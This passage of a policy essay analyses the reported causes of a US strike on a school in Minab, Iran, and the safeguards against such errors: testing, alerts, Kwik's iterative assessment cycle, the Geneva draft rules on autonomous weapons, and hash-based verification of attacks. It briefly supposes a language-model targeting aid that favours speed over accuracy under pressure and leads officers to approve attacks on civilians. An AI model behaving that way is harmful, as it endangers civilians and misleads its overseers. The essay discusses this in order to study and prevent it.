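Accounts of the timing also differ. A father waiting outside the school told the Washington Post that two more blasts followed the first within five or ten seconds. Just Security's legal analysis, *When Intelligence Fails*, describes a gap long enough for the principal to move pupils to a prayer room and telephone parents before a second missile hit that room. If the father is right, nobody had time to call off the later missiles. If the gap was longer, investigators need to know whether anyone was watching and could have intervened.

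Most of the explanation for the strike comes from unnamed officials. A person familiar with a preliminary inquiry told reporters it had found that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, relied on target coordinates based on outdated DIA data (Hürriyet Daily News). A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. These accounts are broadly consistent, but the news organisations may have relied on some of the same people. Some details also conflict. For example, one person told the Washington Post that the target list described the building as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot nearby.

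Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Neither statement settles what role, if any, AI played. The Pentagon has not published the system's records, which would be the best evidence.

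The Pentagon opened a formal inquiry into the strike in March, which NPR (2026) described as an attempt to determine how the mistake happened, not whether US forces had made it. Lawmakers said that an officer from outside Central Command had submitted a report in April and that the command had held it since, according to Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. Members of Congress demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Trump told Fox News that month that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

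### Reported causes and possible safeguards

Press reports give three main causes of the strike: outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Without the Pentagon's findings, any attempt to match these causes to safeguards is interpretation, and the official account may later contradict it.

Outdated intelligence is the explanation for the strike with the most support. Software could guard against it by refusing to pass on a target unless someone had examined it within, say, 30 days. This limit would be easy to enforce because dates are easy to measure, but it might still have let the school through. Senator Kaine (2026), drawing on press reports, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that officials had kept revalidating the school as a military target after an analyst questioned it in 2019. If each reviewer renewed the entry without looking at new evidence, its date would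 have seemed current. A useful check would therefore record which images the reviewer examined and when a satellite took them.

Newer images alone might not have prevented the strike. According to The Decoder, the military reportedly used seven-year-old imagery, which would date it to about 2019, when the wall, the separate entrances and the play area already existed. The "military" label was older than the imagery, so someone needed to check the label against it.

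A no-strike list could have prompted that comparison. It names protected places, such as schools and hospitals, and software can check every proposed target against it. The list needs its own sources of information. If planners had compiled it from the same DIA database, the school would have been missing from it for the same reason that it was among the targets. The school's website and public maps could have provided an independent check. An enemy might register false schools online to protect a base, so a match should trigger closer review by an analyst rather than an automatic ban.

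Lawyers already examine individual targets, but Just Security points out that a lawyer who received the DIA's old label would not have found the error. A legal review of Maven itself before fielding might have found the weakness earlier, but the United States does not require one for decision-support software. The reviewer could have approved the system on condition that it displayed the age of its evidence and blocked old entries. This would have worked only if the reviewer had asked where the target data came from as well as how accurately the software processed it.

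#### Warnings that nobody acted on

In 2019, an analyst flagged changes at the Minab site in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's summary of Los Angeles Times reporting. At least two intelligence databases have reportedly never been linked to the target database.

Testing the whole targeting process would have been the best way to discover this. Testers could enter a note in the analysts' tool that a building has become a clinic, and check whether a warning appears beside the target on the commander's screen. Each program could pass its own tests even if the note never produced that warning. Testers could also plant 40 outdated targets in an exercise and count how many pass vetting.

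The second set of warnings did reach people. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says the platform planners used to develop targets included alerts to recheck old intelligence. Two of Cohen's sources said senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Better links between databases would not have prevented commanders from doing so. The software could instead hold a target until a named officer recorded a reason for overriding the alert, which would at least make someone answerable.

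That rule would stop working if there were too many alerts. If 400 of 1,000 targets had alerts, officers would probably start typing the same reason each time. Engineers could reserve the strictest hold for old entries near homes, schools or busy streets, and use a milder warning for one at an isolated radar station.

The alerts may also affect legal responsibility. Before CNN reported on them, Just Security wrote that commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible for a systemic intelligence failure unless someone had specifically warned them. An alert that information is old makes ignorance a weaker defence, even though it does not identify a building as a school. Just Security considered a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law more realistic, since prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended to hit a school.

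#### Whether a slower campaign would have helped

A lower tempo protects civilians only if people use the extra time for checks. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to compare a target with recent imagery and public maps. Checking 1,000 targets would then take 500 hours, or about three working days for 20 analysts. Analysts could have done most of these checks before the war, so they need not have slowed the campaign much.

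The military argument for speed is that rapid strikes reduced Iran's ability to hit back. This is convincing for missile launchers, which can move or fire, but much weaker for a building that had stood beside a naval base for years. Commanders could have struck the launchers at once and postponed fixed targets whose entries were out of date. Human Rights Watch also argues that an attacker that chooses an AI-enabled method that shortens the time for checks cannot use the lack of time as a legal excuse.

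#### How much to blame AI

The evidence for over-reliance on AI is the weakest of the three. According to Newser, former officials and others familiar with the operation told Semafor that people had made mistakes throughout the targeting process. Analysts reportedly missed changes in satellite images and failed to enter or notice information about the school. Just Security notes that officials also thought an AI-assisted system was unlikely to have caused the error.

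But AI could have made an old human error harder to catch. Just Security suggests that Maven may have given the DIA's label "a false aura of analytical confidence". A ranked target with exact coordinates looks like fresh analysis even if the underlying entry is ten years old. AI may also have produced more targets than analysts could keep up with. One person told the Washington Post that the volume of data and targets could have overwhelmed the staff.

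An experiment could separate the effect of Maven's rankings from the effect of workload. Two groups of analysts would have the same amount of time to vet the same list of targets, with some errors planted in it. One group would see the rankings and the other only the raw entries. If the first group missed more of the errors, the rankings would be making people less careful. If both groups did equally badly when testers doubled the number of targets, the workload would be the more likely cause.

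### Safeguards after fielding

Some faults will escape every earlier check, so armed forces also need ways to find them in use and prevent a repetition.

| Safeguard | Purpose | What is known in the Minab case |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Preserve the data, software output and human decisions behind each strike | Public evidence doesn't show whether Maven proposed the school |
| Incident reporting | Pass errors and near misses to other units and to headquarters | The analyst's 2019 note reportedly stayed in a separate tool |
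| Civilian-harm investigation | Establish who died and why | The Pentagon has kept its findings secret |
| Suspension | Stop or restrict use until people understand the fault | No public finding explains which restrictions, if any, followed |

An investigation normally overlaps with damage assessment, in which analysts determine what a strike hit and achieved. According to Cohen, the military completed the first two stages of the assessment for Minab within a week, and the results indicated American responsibility. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant intelligence, but nobody had ordered this stage by early July. One US official said that the formal inquiry was meant to replace it and that the two could not run together, but one of Cohen's sources said both could have gone ahead.

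Central Command also restricted the information from interviews to a handful of officers, Cohen's sources said, although it could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. An inquiry has good reasons to protect witnesses and evidence, but the command could have told every targeting team, without naming anyone, to recheck old entries for sites beside military bases. The incident repository that US senators proposed would need to send such warnings quickly, as well as store reports for later study.

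The Pentagon had been building a specialist staff for this work. In 2022, under Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, it adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, and Congress wrote a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law. The center was to collect lessons and help commanders understand where civilians lived and worked. In March 2025, news outlets reported that the Pentagon under Hegseth was moving to close the center and the policy office that dealt with civilian harm. A defense secretary can leave the center with few staff even while the law behind it remains in force. A year later, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the Minab findings showed a need for reform and accountability in the US military.

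No published finding links those cuts to the school strike, whose reported causes go back years. Still, specialists in civilian harm are well suited to maintain an independent no-strike check and to insist on an investigation when a commander would rather not have one.

### Iterative Assessment

Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, proposes a way to connect these safeguards. Jonathan Kwik is a researcher at the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague. He starts from the premise that careful testing will miss some faults in AI, and that armies should therefore concentrate on preventing the second accident as well as the first. The procedure is a cycle:

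1. **Review provisionally.** Lawyers approve a system on the evidence available and treat that approval as open to revision.
2. **Monitor each use.** The system logs its inputs and outputs, while surveillance teams look for civilian harm after attacks.
3. **Share reports.** Units send reports to one another and to their superiors, who look for patterns.
4. **Respond at once.** Commanders restrict or suspend the system as soon as they have reason to doubt it.
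5. **Review again.** Lawyers use the new evidence to confirm, limit or withdraw the original approval.

The cycle fills a gap in rules that require a new legal review only after someone modifies a weapon. Kwik imagines an autonomous drone that mistakes civilians for targets when it detects a pattern on their traditional clothing from a particular angle. The fault was there when lawyers approved the drone, and neither the software nor the surroundings have changed since, but discovering the fault should be enough to reopen the review.

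Units need to share their reports because a single unit may see too few errors to recognize a fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tests put the drone's error rate at one attack in 1,000. Ten platoons each carry out 100 attacks, and each kills one civilian by mistake. If the tests were right, a platoon would have about a 10% chance of at least one error, so its commander could reasonably put it down to bad luck. But ten errors in 1,000 attacks would occur by chance less than once in a million times, if the errors were independent, so someone who saw all the reports could tell that the drone had a fault.

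Kwik would let commanders respond in different ways, such as grounding the drone, flying it only where surveillance shows no local civilians, or using it only for defence. But until engineers find the cause, the precaution should cover every plausible explanation. Avoiding only people in the distinctive clothing would not be enough, because the link to clothing is still a guess at that stage.

His second example is a decision-support system built on a language model. When officers under pressure write hurried requests, the model favours speed over accuracy, which leads the officers to approve attacks on civilians. Kwik thinks suspending the system is the only adequate immediate response. Telling officers to avoid words such as "faster" would deal with one trigger, but a model that reacts to urgency might also react to anger or desperation.

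#### Can repeated assessment survive a war?

The main objection is that armies will abandon this cycle when they need it most. Surveillance aircraft being used to count civilian dead cannot look for the next target. Officers who are too busy to check a target before a strike are unlikely to study it afterwards. Kwik accepts much of this, citing research by Hathaway and Khan which found that American assessments after attacks often lacked resources and complete data, and that they focused on whether forces needed to strike again.

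Part of his reply is that systems could do more of the work by recording their own inputs and outputs, as the Navy's Aegis combat system and airliners' flight recorders do. Manufacturers could build this in before a war. He also presents the cycle as best practice that armies can adopt as far as feasible, not as a binding legal rule.

This is a good answer for logging but a weaker one for investigation. A log can show that Maven displayed an old label, but not that the building contained children. To establish that, someone still has to examine images, read local reports and, where possible, talk to witnesses. Secrecy can also stop the cycle after the investigation is finished. In the Minab case, an investigator reportedly produced a report within two months, which the command then withheld.

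Incentives are a further problem. Kwik notes that commanders lack criminal intent if they did not know of a risk at the time. Once reports reveal a fault in the system, continuing to use it becomes unreasonable. A commander who cares mainly about avoiding blame might therefore prefer not to receive the reports. Kwik assumes that users act in good faith, so his framework doesn't solve this problem.

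Human Rights Watch welcomes responsible iteration but argues that armies must not use the battlefield as a substitute for testing before fielding, because withdrawing a faulty system does nothing for the people it has already harmed. Kwik agrees that his cycle should add to earlier testing and review, not replace them. But a government under pressure to field a system quickly may cite its monitoring plans as a reason to test less.

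Armies could make the cycle harder to abandon by setting its triggers in peacetime. For example, an approval might lapse after two similar mistaken attacks unless an officer outside the unit renewed it within a day. Commanders could still keep a system they badly needed, but that officer would have to accept the risk and sign for it.

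## The Geneva draft rules on autonomous weapons

A government can usually drop a safeguard it adopted on its own, but rules agreed between states would be harder to abandon. Governments have discussed such rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years, and in September 2026 their experts agreed on draft provisions. The text isn't a treaty, and in November states put off deciding whether to make it one.

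### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty from the early 1980s with 128 member states. The convention's detailed rules are in separate protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be legally binding, but only on the states that joined it.

The convention's members decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal. The rule also helps keep the United States, Russia, China and Israel in the talks. When members could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, supporters of a ban negotiated treaties outside the convention, in 1997 and 2008, and the largest military powers did not join. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) points out that states could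 take autonomous weapons outside the convention too, or move the talks to the UN General Assembly, which doesn't need consensus.

A group of governmental experts has led the work since 2017. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting the content of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on.

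### The draft of December 2025

The draft of 18 December 2025 covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. It does not cover decision-support software such as Maven or Gospel. The strike on the school in Minab would fall outside the draft because people approved the targets.

The wording of the GGE on LAWS draft matters as much as its measures, because the draft uses "prohibited", "shall" or "must" for some provisions and "should" for others.

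| Measure | Wording | Does existing law already require it? |
|---|---|---|
| No use of weapons that cannot comply with IHL | "prohibited" | Yes |
| No use where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires | "prohibited" | Yes |
| No making, stockpiling or transfer of weapons that cannot comply with IHL | "shall refrain" | Partly |
| Limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements | "should" | Only where a lawful attack depends on them |
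| Timely deactivation, self-destruction or both | "should" | Not expressly |
| Legal review of new and significantly modified weapons | "should" | Yes, for parties to Additional Protocol I |
| Testing, including realistic simulations | "should" | Not expressly |
| Training in what the weapon can and cannot do | "should" | Not expressly |
| Measures against biased data and automation bias | "should" | Not expressly |
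| Investigation of incidents that may have broken IHL | "must" | Largely |

The draft's mandatory parts mostly restate rules that states have already accepted. Most of the new safeguards, such as limits on the number of engagements, are recommendations, so a state could follow all the mandatory parts without changing much. This isn't surprising in a text that needs every government's consent.

Some of the recommendations would be valuable if armies followed them. Suppose an army sends out 20 tank-hunting drones, each limited to three attacks before it must return. If the enemy finds a disguise that makes the drones choose the wrong target every time, they can make at most 60 wrong attacks before anyone examines the results. The limit works even if no tester foresaw the disguise. But the draft gives no numbers, so an army could allow each drone 30 attacks and still have set a limit.

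The wording on deactivation is usefully flexible. If the enemy jams the link and nobody can recall a weapon, the weapon could still meet the standard by shutting itself down. The draft also recommends that a weapon be unable to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during use. That would rule out the most worrying kind of drone that retrains itself in flight.

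*Box IV* (2026), a statement by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots to the experts' March session, argues that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave. The draft mentions simulation as one form of testing, so an army could combine it with live trials, as the X-62A programme did. But the draft doesn't specifically recommend live trials or set a standard for judging whether a simulation is realistic.

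The coalition also argues that engineers can reduce bias in a weapon's data but cannot eliminate it, and gives this as a reason to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

The duty to investigate covers only incidents that may violate IHL, and shooting down a friendly aircraft by mistake normally doesn't. A state could therefore comply without investigating accidents like the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, even though such accidents can reveal faults that later kill civilians.

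### The objection to "should" for legal review

Stop Killer Robots objected that the draft only recommended legal review, which Article 36 already requires of parties to Additional Protocol I. It argued that all the draft's protective measures should become legal requirements. The coalition also wanted to remove the word "significant" from the clause on reviewing modified weapons, because it could lead to overly permissive interpretations. Engineers often cannot tell whether a change is significant until they have tested it, as the retrained drone showed.

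Defenders of the draft could reply that its list of recommendations applies "in addition to" states' legal obligations, so it leaves Article 36 intact. A recommendation might also be the most the United States and other countries outside the protocol would accept. But a government could later cite the wording as evidence that states don't consider legal review a general duty, which would further weaken the case that Article 36 has become customary law.

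### What changed by September 2026

The experts officially adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, although Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The experts sent this version of the report to the convention's Review Conference in November.

The wording on legal review was strengthened to the "must" that campaigners wanted, but this created no new duty for the states that most lacked one. In a statement transcribed by the United Nations hours before adoption, Turkey listed the paragraph on legal review among those that used "must", but accepted these paragraphs only as a description of duties that each state already has. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so on its reading the stronger verb adds nothing to its obligations.

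The definition also changed, from a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technological components in the December draft to components "operating together" in the final text. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari gives the example of a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. Because the battery can fire without the data, the old wording would probably have excluded the station. The new wording might include it, along with many sensors and programs that feed a targeting network, and a state might then have to review them under Article 36. The chair maintained that the two versions mean the same thing.

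The final text also refers to what a system is "capable of" doing. The chair put on record that a weapon's purpose and primary function don't matter. On that reading, a Patriot battery would count as autonomous even when its crew approved every launch, because it can also fire automatically. Under the US directive, by contrast, whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends partly on how it is intended to work.

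The chair's explanation of targets is close to the American approach because it distinguishes between a particular formation that people have identified and a class of targets from which the weapon selects.

Other changes removed safeguards. The chair deleted the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons. In a session transcribed by the United Nations (2026), the chair explained that some governments rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The paragraph was weakened by an exception that let states keep a few prohibited weapons for training and developing countermeasures, but it was the only part of the December draft that dealt directly with owning such weapons.

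According to Human Rights Watch, the final text also dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It narrowed the scope from all international law to international humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changing widely supported provisions. Austria also complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

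The loss of the four technical terms leaves testers and legal reviewers without an agreed list of qualities to look for. A state still needs some predictability to obey IHL, because it cannot limit effects that it cannot foresee. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August, had described the paragraph containing these terms as essential.

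By July the experts had already removed a limit the ICRC valued, which would have restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects are lawful targets only because of how they are used. A civilian bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target in the morning, but by afternoon it may be carrying civilians again. A tank is much less likely to change status between the weapon's launch and its attack.

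The chair described the result more positively. Presenting the report at a preparatory meeting, he called it "a monumental result" and said that it still contained measures for various stages of a weapon's life, according to the UN transcript. Both descriptions can be right, because the experts kept several kinds of safeguard but removed much of the detail that would have made them easier to apply.

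### Who wants a treaty and who does not

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Supporters argue that governments wrote the existing laws of war without automated targeting in mind. Austria also fears that without a common rule each country will interpret the law in its own way, which would weaken it.

Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. It argues that IHL already applies fully to autonomous weapons, that the weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The United States prefers voluntary norms to an immediate treaty. According to Bruun and colleagues, American diplomats have also argued that human judgement and control are useful guidance for complying with IHL but are not existing legal requirements. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC think IHL already implicitly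 requires both.

Russia and the United States are right that international humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. An attack that would be indiscriminate with a cannon is also indiscriminate with a drone. But the law gives little guidance on how an army should make sure it uses a machine lawfully, such as how often to test the software or how long a weapon may search without supervision. A treaty could answer some of those questions, but detailed rules could work badly if the technology they were written for soon became obsolete, and amending them would again require agreement among many governments.

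Many governments have taken positions between these two. In September 2025 Brazil delivered a statement on behalf of 42 countries, including France and Germany, that called for negotiations without specifying whether the result should be binding. Britain wanted a mandate that would preserve the experts' consensus. China supported further rules under the convention but, like Britain, did not commit to a treaty at the September preparatory meeting.

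These differences make counts of support hard to compare. Human Rights Watch reported that 76 states backed negotiations by September 2026, including 70 members of the convention, a majority of its membership. By November the count had reached 98. Stop Killer Robots' headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, suggests that all of them wanted a treaty, but Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one.

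The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want a treaty that goes further than the experts' text and bans autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also worries that police forces, armed groups or criminals could acquire these weapons. Despite the missing provisions, the ICRC considered the July draft a strong enough basis for negotiations.

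### The outcome of 21 November 2026

Supporters of a treaty had hoped that the Review Conference would begin formal negotiations. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the group of seven proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. He still called for a draft protocol, which would have been a step towards a binding result.

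On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two years to draft "an international instrument" instead. The group will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and states will make that decision once the drafting ends. Reuters reported that Russia's opposition had weakened the outcome (*'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*, The News International, 2026). A diplomat from a country that supports new laws said the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

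Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate at least requires the experts to work towards an instrument, whereas their previous one required them to work only on its elements. But the consensus rule still applies, so any government can block a binding protocol in 2028, even if the others have made concessions over the previous two years to win its support.

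The experts' text also has no procedure for checking whether states comply. For now it is a voluntary standard, and its influence depends on whether governments write it into their own rules.

### Voluntary declarations and summits

In 2023 the United States launched a separate set of voluntary standards, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 governments have endorsed. The declaration recommends legal reviews, testing throughout a system's life, training, oversight by senior officials and the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. It is broader than the Geneva text because it covers decision-support software as well as weapons.

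The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) the same year, and both the United States and China endorsed its joint statement. More than 60 countries, including the United States but not China, supported the "Blueprint for Action" at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. Support fell at the third, in Spain in February 2026. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed "Pathways to Action". The United States, China, Russia and Israel declined to sign.

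The later text may have attracted fewer signatures partly because it was more specific, as it was meant to turn earlier principles into practical steps. Politics had also changed, with the Trump administration making faster adoption of military AI a priority. Because the process was voluntary, a government could stop supporting it without withdrawing from a treaty.

### Whether voluntary standards spread faster

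Supporters of voluntary standards argue that they spread good practice faster than a treaty could. Governments have agreed on them faster. They produced the Political Declaration and two REAIM summit texts within two years, while the Geneva talks have lasted more than a decade without producing a binding rule. Voluntary standards can also cover targeting software, which many states would probably resist putting in a treaty.

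There is little public evidence that the draft rules have changed what armies do. A good test would compare endorsing states before and after they signed, to see whether more of them set up legal review committees, published testing rules or refused to buy systems that had failed a trial. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

The United States is the easiest signatory to examine, and its record is discouraging. Before the country launched the declaration, its directive on autonomous weapons already required testing and senior review, so those practices cannot be a result of signing. Three years after the launch, it still had no published rules specifically for software that recommends targets, although the declaration covers such software. It had also halved the staff of its independent test office.

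The evidence is better for small-scale cooperation that needed no treaty, such as Australia's expert meetings and published guide on legal review. But these efforts probably reach mostly states that already take review seriously.

Binding rules also have a poor record. Few of the states that Article 36 binds are known to review their weapons, while the United States does so without being bound. This suggests that a state's legal staff, budget and habits can matter more than whether a rule is binding. States might also widely ignore a protocol that obliged them to test and review autonomous weapons, unless it helped them build the institutions to do so and gave them a way to notice when others had not built them.

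Even when compliance is patchy, a binding rule gives lawyers and legislators inside a government something firmer to cite when a minister wants to skip a test, and it remains in force after an election. The United States supported the REAIM text in 2024 but declined to sign the next one in 2026, after a change of administration. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the West Point experiment on automation bias, warned after the Spanish summit that multilateral negotiations risk becoming "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". A treaty faces the same risk, especially if the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons refuse to join it.

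## Proposals for checking other states' compliance

Even if every major military power joined a treaty on autonomous weapons, each would want evidence that the others were complying. The text agreed in Geneva has no procedure for providing it. Treaty verification is meant to remove the fear that other states are secretly keeping banned weapons. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) explains that this fear can undo a treaty, because it gives even a state that joined in good faith reason to keep some of those weapons itself.

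### Why autonomous weapons are hard to inspect

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) consider a drone that already finds, tracks and ranks targets and waits only for a "go" signal. They warn that making it fully autonomous could be as simple as changing a software setting, which would leave no visible trace on the drone.

Inspectors could ask to read the software, but armed forces would probably refuse, because the code might show a rival how to fool the weapon. Gubrud (2014) acknowledges in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that even well-documented software is hard to interpret and that a state could deliberately obscure it. Neural networks make this harder. Küsters and Conradie (2026) write in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that two systems with identical chips and code can behave very differently depending on their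 training. The owner could also replace the software after the inspection.

No instrument can detect from outside whether a drone's software will wait for a person's approval. Nuclear inspectors have had an easier version of this problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet-designed missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, that looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, because their warheads were arranged differently.

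Secrecy also makes compliance hard to check. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on work by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without endangering the state that allows it. A rival who counts missiles learns fairly little about how to defeat them, but proving a drone's compliance would mean revealing its software, which is one of the things its owner most wants to hide.

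### What makes chemical weapons inspection possible

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the possession of chemical weapons as well as their use. Member states declare their stockpiles and relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors to check. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes how inspectors examine buildings and equipment, read records, interview people and take samples. Samples sent off-site go for analysis to laboratories that regularly pass the OPCW's proficiency tests.

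Ralf Trapp, a chemist who advised the convention's negotiators, sets three conditions for a technical check of this kind. The finding must bear directly on whether the state has broken a rule. The method must be generally accepted and have a known margin of error. There must be agreed criteria for turning the result into a legal or political conclusion. Chemical checks can meet all three conditions. For example, according to Singapore Customs, some factories become subject to routine inspection when they handle more than 10 kilograms a year of one tightly controlled group of chemicals, while for others the threshold is 200 tonnes. Inspectors can check a factory's records and equipment against these thresholds.

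Having civilian uses doesn't by itself make AI impossible to inspect, since chemicals have them too and are inspected under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention defines a chemical weapon partly by its intended purpose, and inspectors rely on risk assessment and spot checks because they cannot account for every kilogram. But a hidden nerve-agent shell is evidence of a violation wherever they find it. If a treaty banned autonomous drones but allowed remotely controlled ones, a hidden drone would be much weaker evidence, because it might be a permitted type.

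Inspectors have verified the destruction of most of the 97 chemical weapons production facilities that states have declared, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), but they have also missed weapons. Syria declared 26 locations after joining in 2013, but the OPCW had information suggesting that more than 100 others may have been involved (OPCW, 2025). In May 2026, well over a year after Bashar al-Assad's government fell, inspectors reported finding dozens of undeclared munitions, according to the Associated Press (2026). They had been identifying gaps in Syria's declaration for 11 years, according to OPCW's *Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), so they knew the declaration was wrong long before they found the weapons.

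Members can also request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's executive council can block one. But no state has ever requested one, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). A right to inspect is of limited use if governments are unwilling to exercise it for political reasons.

### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann accept that inspectors cannot show in advance that a drone lacks an autonomous mode. They propose checking afterwards whether a person controlled each attack. The scheme assumes a treaty that bans most autonomous weapons, with exceptions for supervised systems that intercept incoming missiles and shells. It would work like this:

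1. The control station records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A tamper-proof device computes a hash of the record, which is a short code that acts as a fingerprint, and stores it with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design would be public.
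3. The station sends the code to a second glass box on the drone, which separately detects when the weapon fires.
4. An international organisation collects the codes during periodic inspections. The state keeps the records themselves.
5. Months later, when the records no longer matter to the fighting, the organisation asks to see some of them. It recomputes each hash and compares it with the one it holds.

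The organisation could choose records at random or because something looked wrong. Altmann suggests two warning signs: reactions too fast for a person, and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the state could have operators to control.

#### A small example

Suppose an army records each attack as a seven-digit number, with four digits for the time, two for the operator and one for the target. If operator 07 attacks target 3 at 14:02, the record is 1402073. The army divides this number by 97 and uses the remainder, 35, as a simple fingerprint. It gives inspectors the fingerprint and keeps the record.

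A year later, the inspectors ask for the record. If the army has changed the operator to 08, the number is 1402083 and the remainder is 45, which doesn't match. This fingerprint is easy to defeat, because adding 97 to the original number gives 1402170, a different record with the same remainder. Real hash functions have vastly more possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same output. Changing a single bit of a video would almost certainly change the output.

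A match proves only that nobody altered the record after the glass box computed its hash.

| What happened | Would the hash match? | Would inspectors see the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator 07 chose the target, and the army kept the record unchanged | Yes | There is no problem |
| The army later changed the operator's number | No | Yes |
| The drone chose the target, and the army faked the record before the hash was made | Yes | Only from other evidence |
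| Operator 07 approved the target without studying it | Yes | Perhaps, from the video |
| The drone chose the target, and nobody made a record | There is no hash | Only from other evidence |

Random checks work well against a state that keeps accurate records. If software chose the target in 100 of a state's 10,000 attacks, inspectors who opened 300 records at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 100. But if the state had faked those 100 records before sealing them, inspectors could open all 10,000 and find no sign that software had chosen any target.

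The second glass box makes missing records harder to hide, because it detects firing independently. Engineers could also put each attack's hash into the next record, so that deleting a record would break the chain. Neither measure helps with a drone the state never registered. Inspectors would then need outside evidence, such as wreckage from 41 strikes when the state has supplied only 40 hashes. Even then, the state could say that a crewed aircraft carried out the extra strike.

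Jamming also makes a missing code ambiguous. If an enemy cut the link just after an operator ordered an attack, the drone might never receive the matching code, and an honest state would look guilty. States that did break the rules could also blame every missing code on jamming.

The scheme could reveal something about the quality of human control, since the video would show if an operator approved 40 targets in a minute. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks. Gubrud and Altmann think a leak of the codes would reveal nothing useful to an enemy. That seems slightly too optimistic, because the times stored with the codes would show when and how often a state had attacked.

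Altmann sees a lack of political will as the main obstacle and says cheating still needs systematic study. The Geneva text poses another difficulty because it doesn't require an operator to control every attack. Engineers could adapt the scheme by sealing a record of the area, duration and types of target that an officer set before launch. Inspectors could later compare those limits with where the drone went and what it hit.

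### Other ways to check

Other proposals would reveal less or depend on different kinds of evidence.

| Measure | What others could check | Who would check | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on numbers, range or deployment areas | Drones, launchers and bases | Other states or an international organisation, using visits and satellites | Hide drones, arm civilian ones or fit larger fuel tanks |
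| Software inspection | The code and model installed that day | Technical inspectors | Load a different version afterwards |
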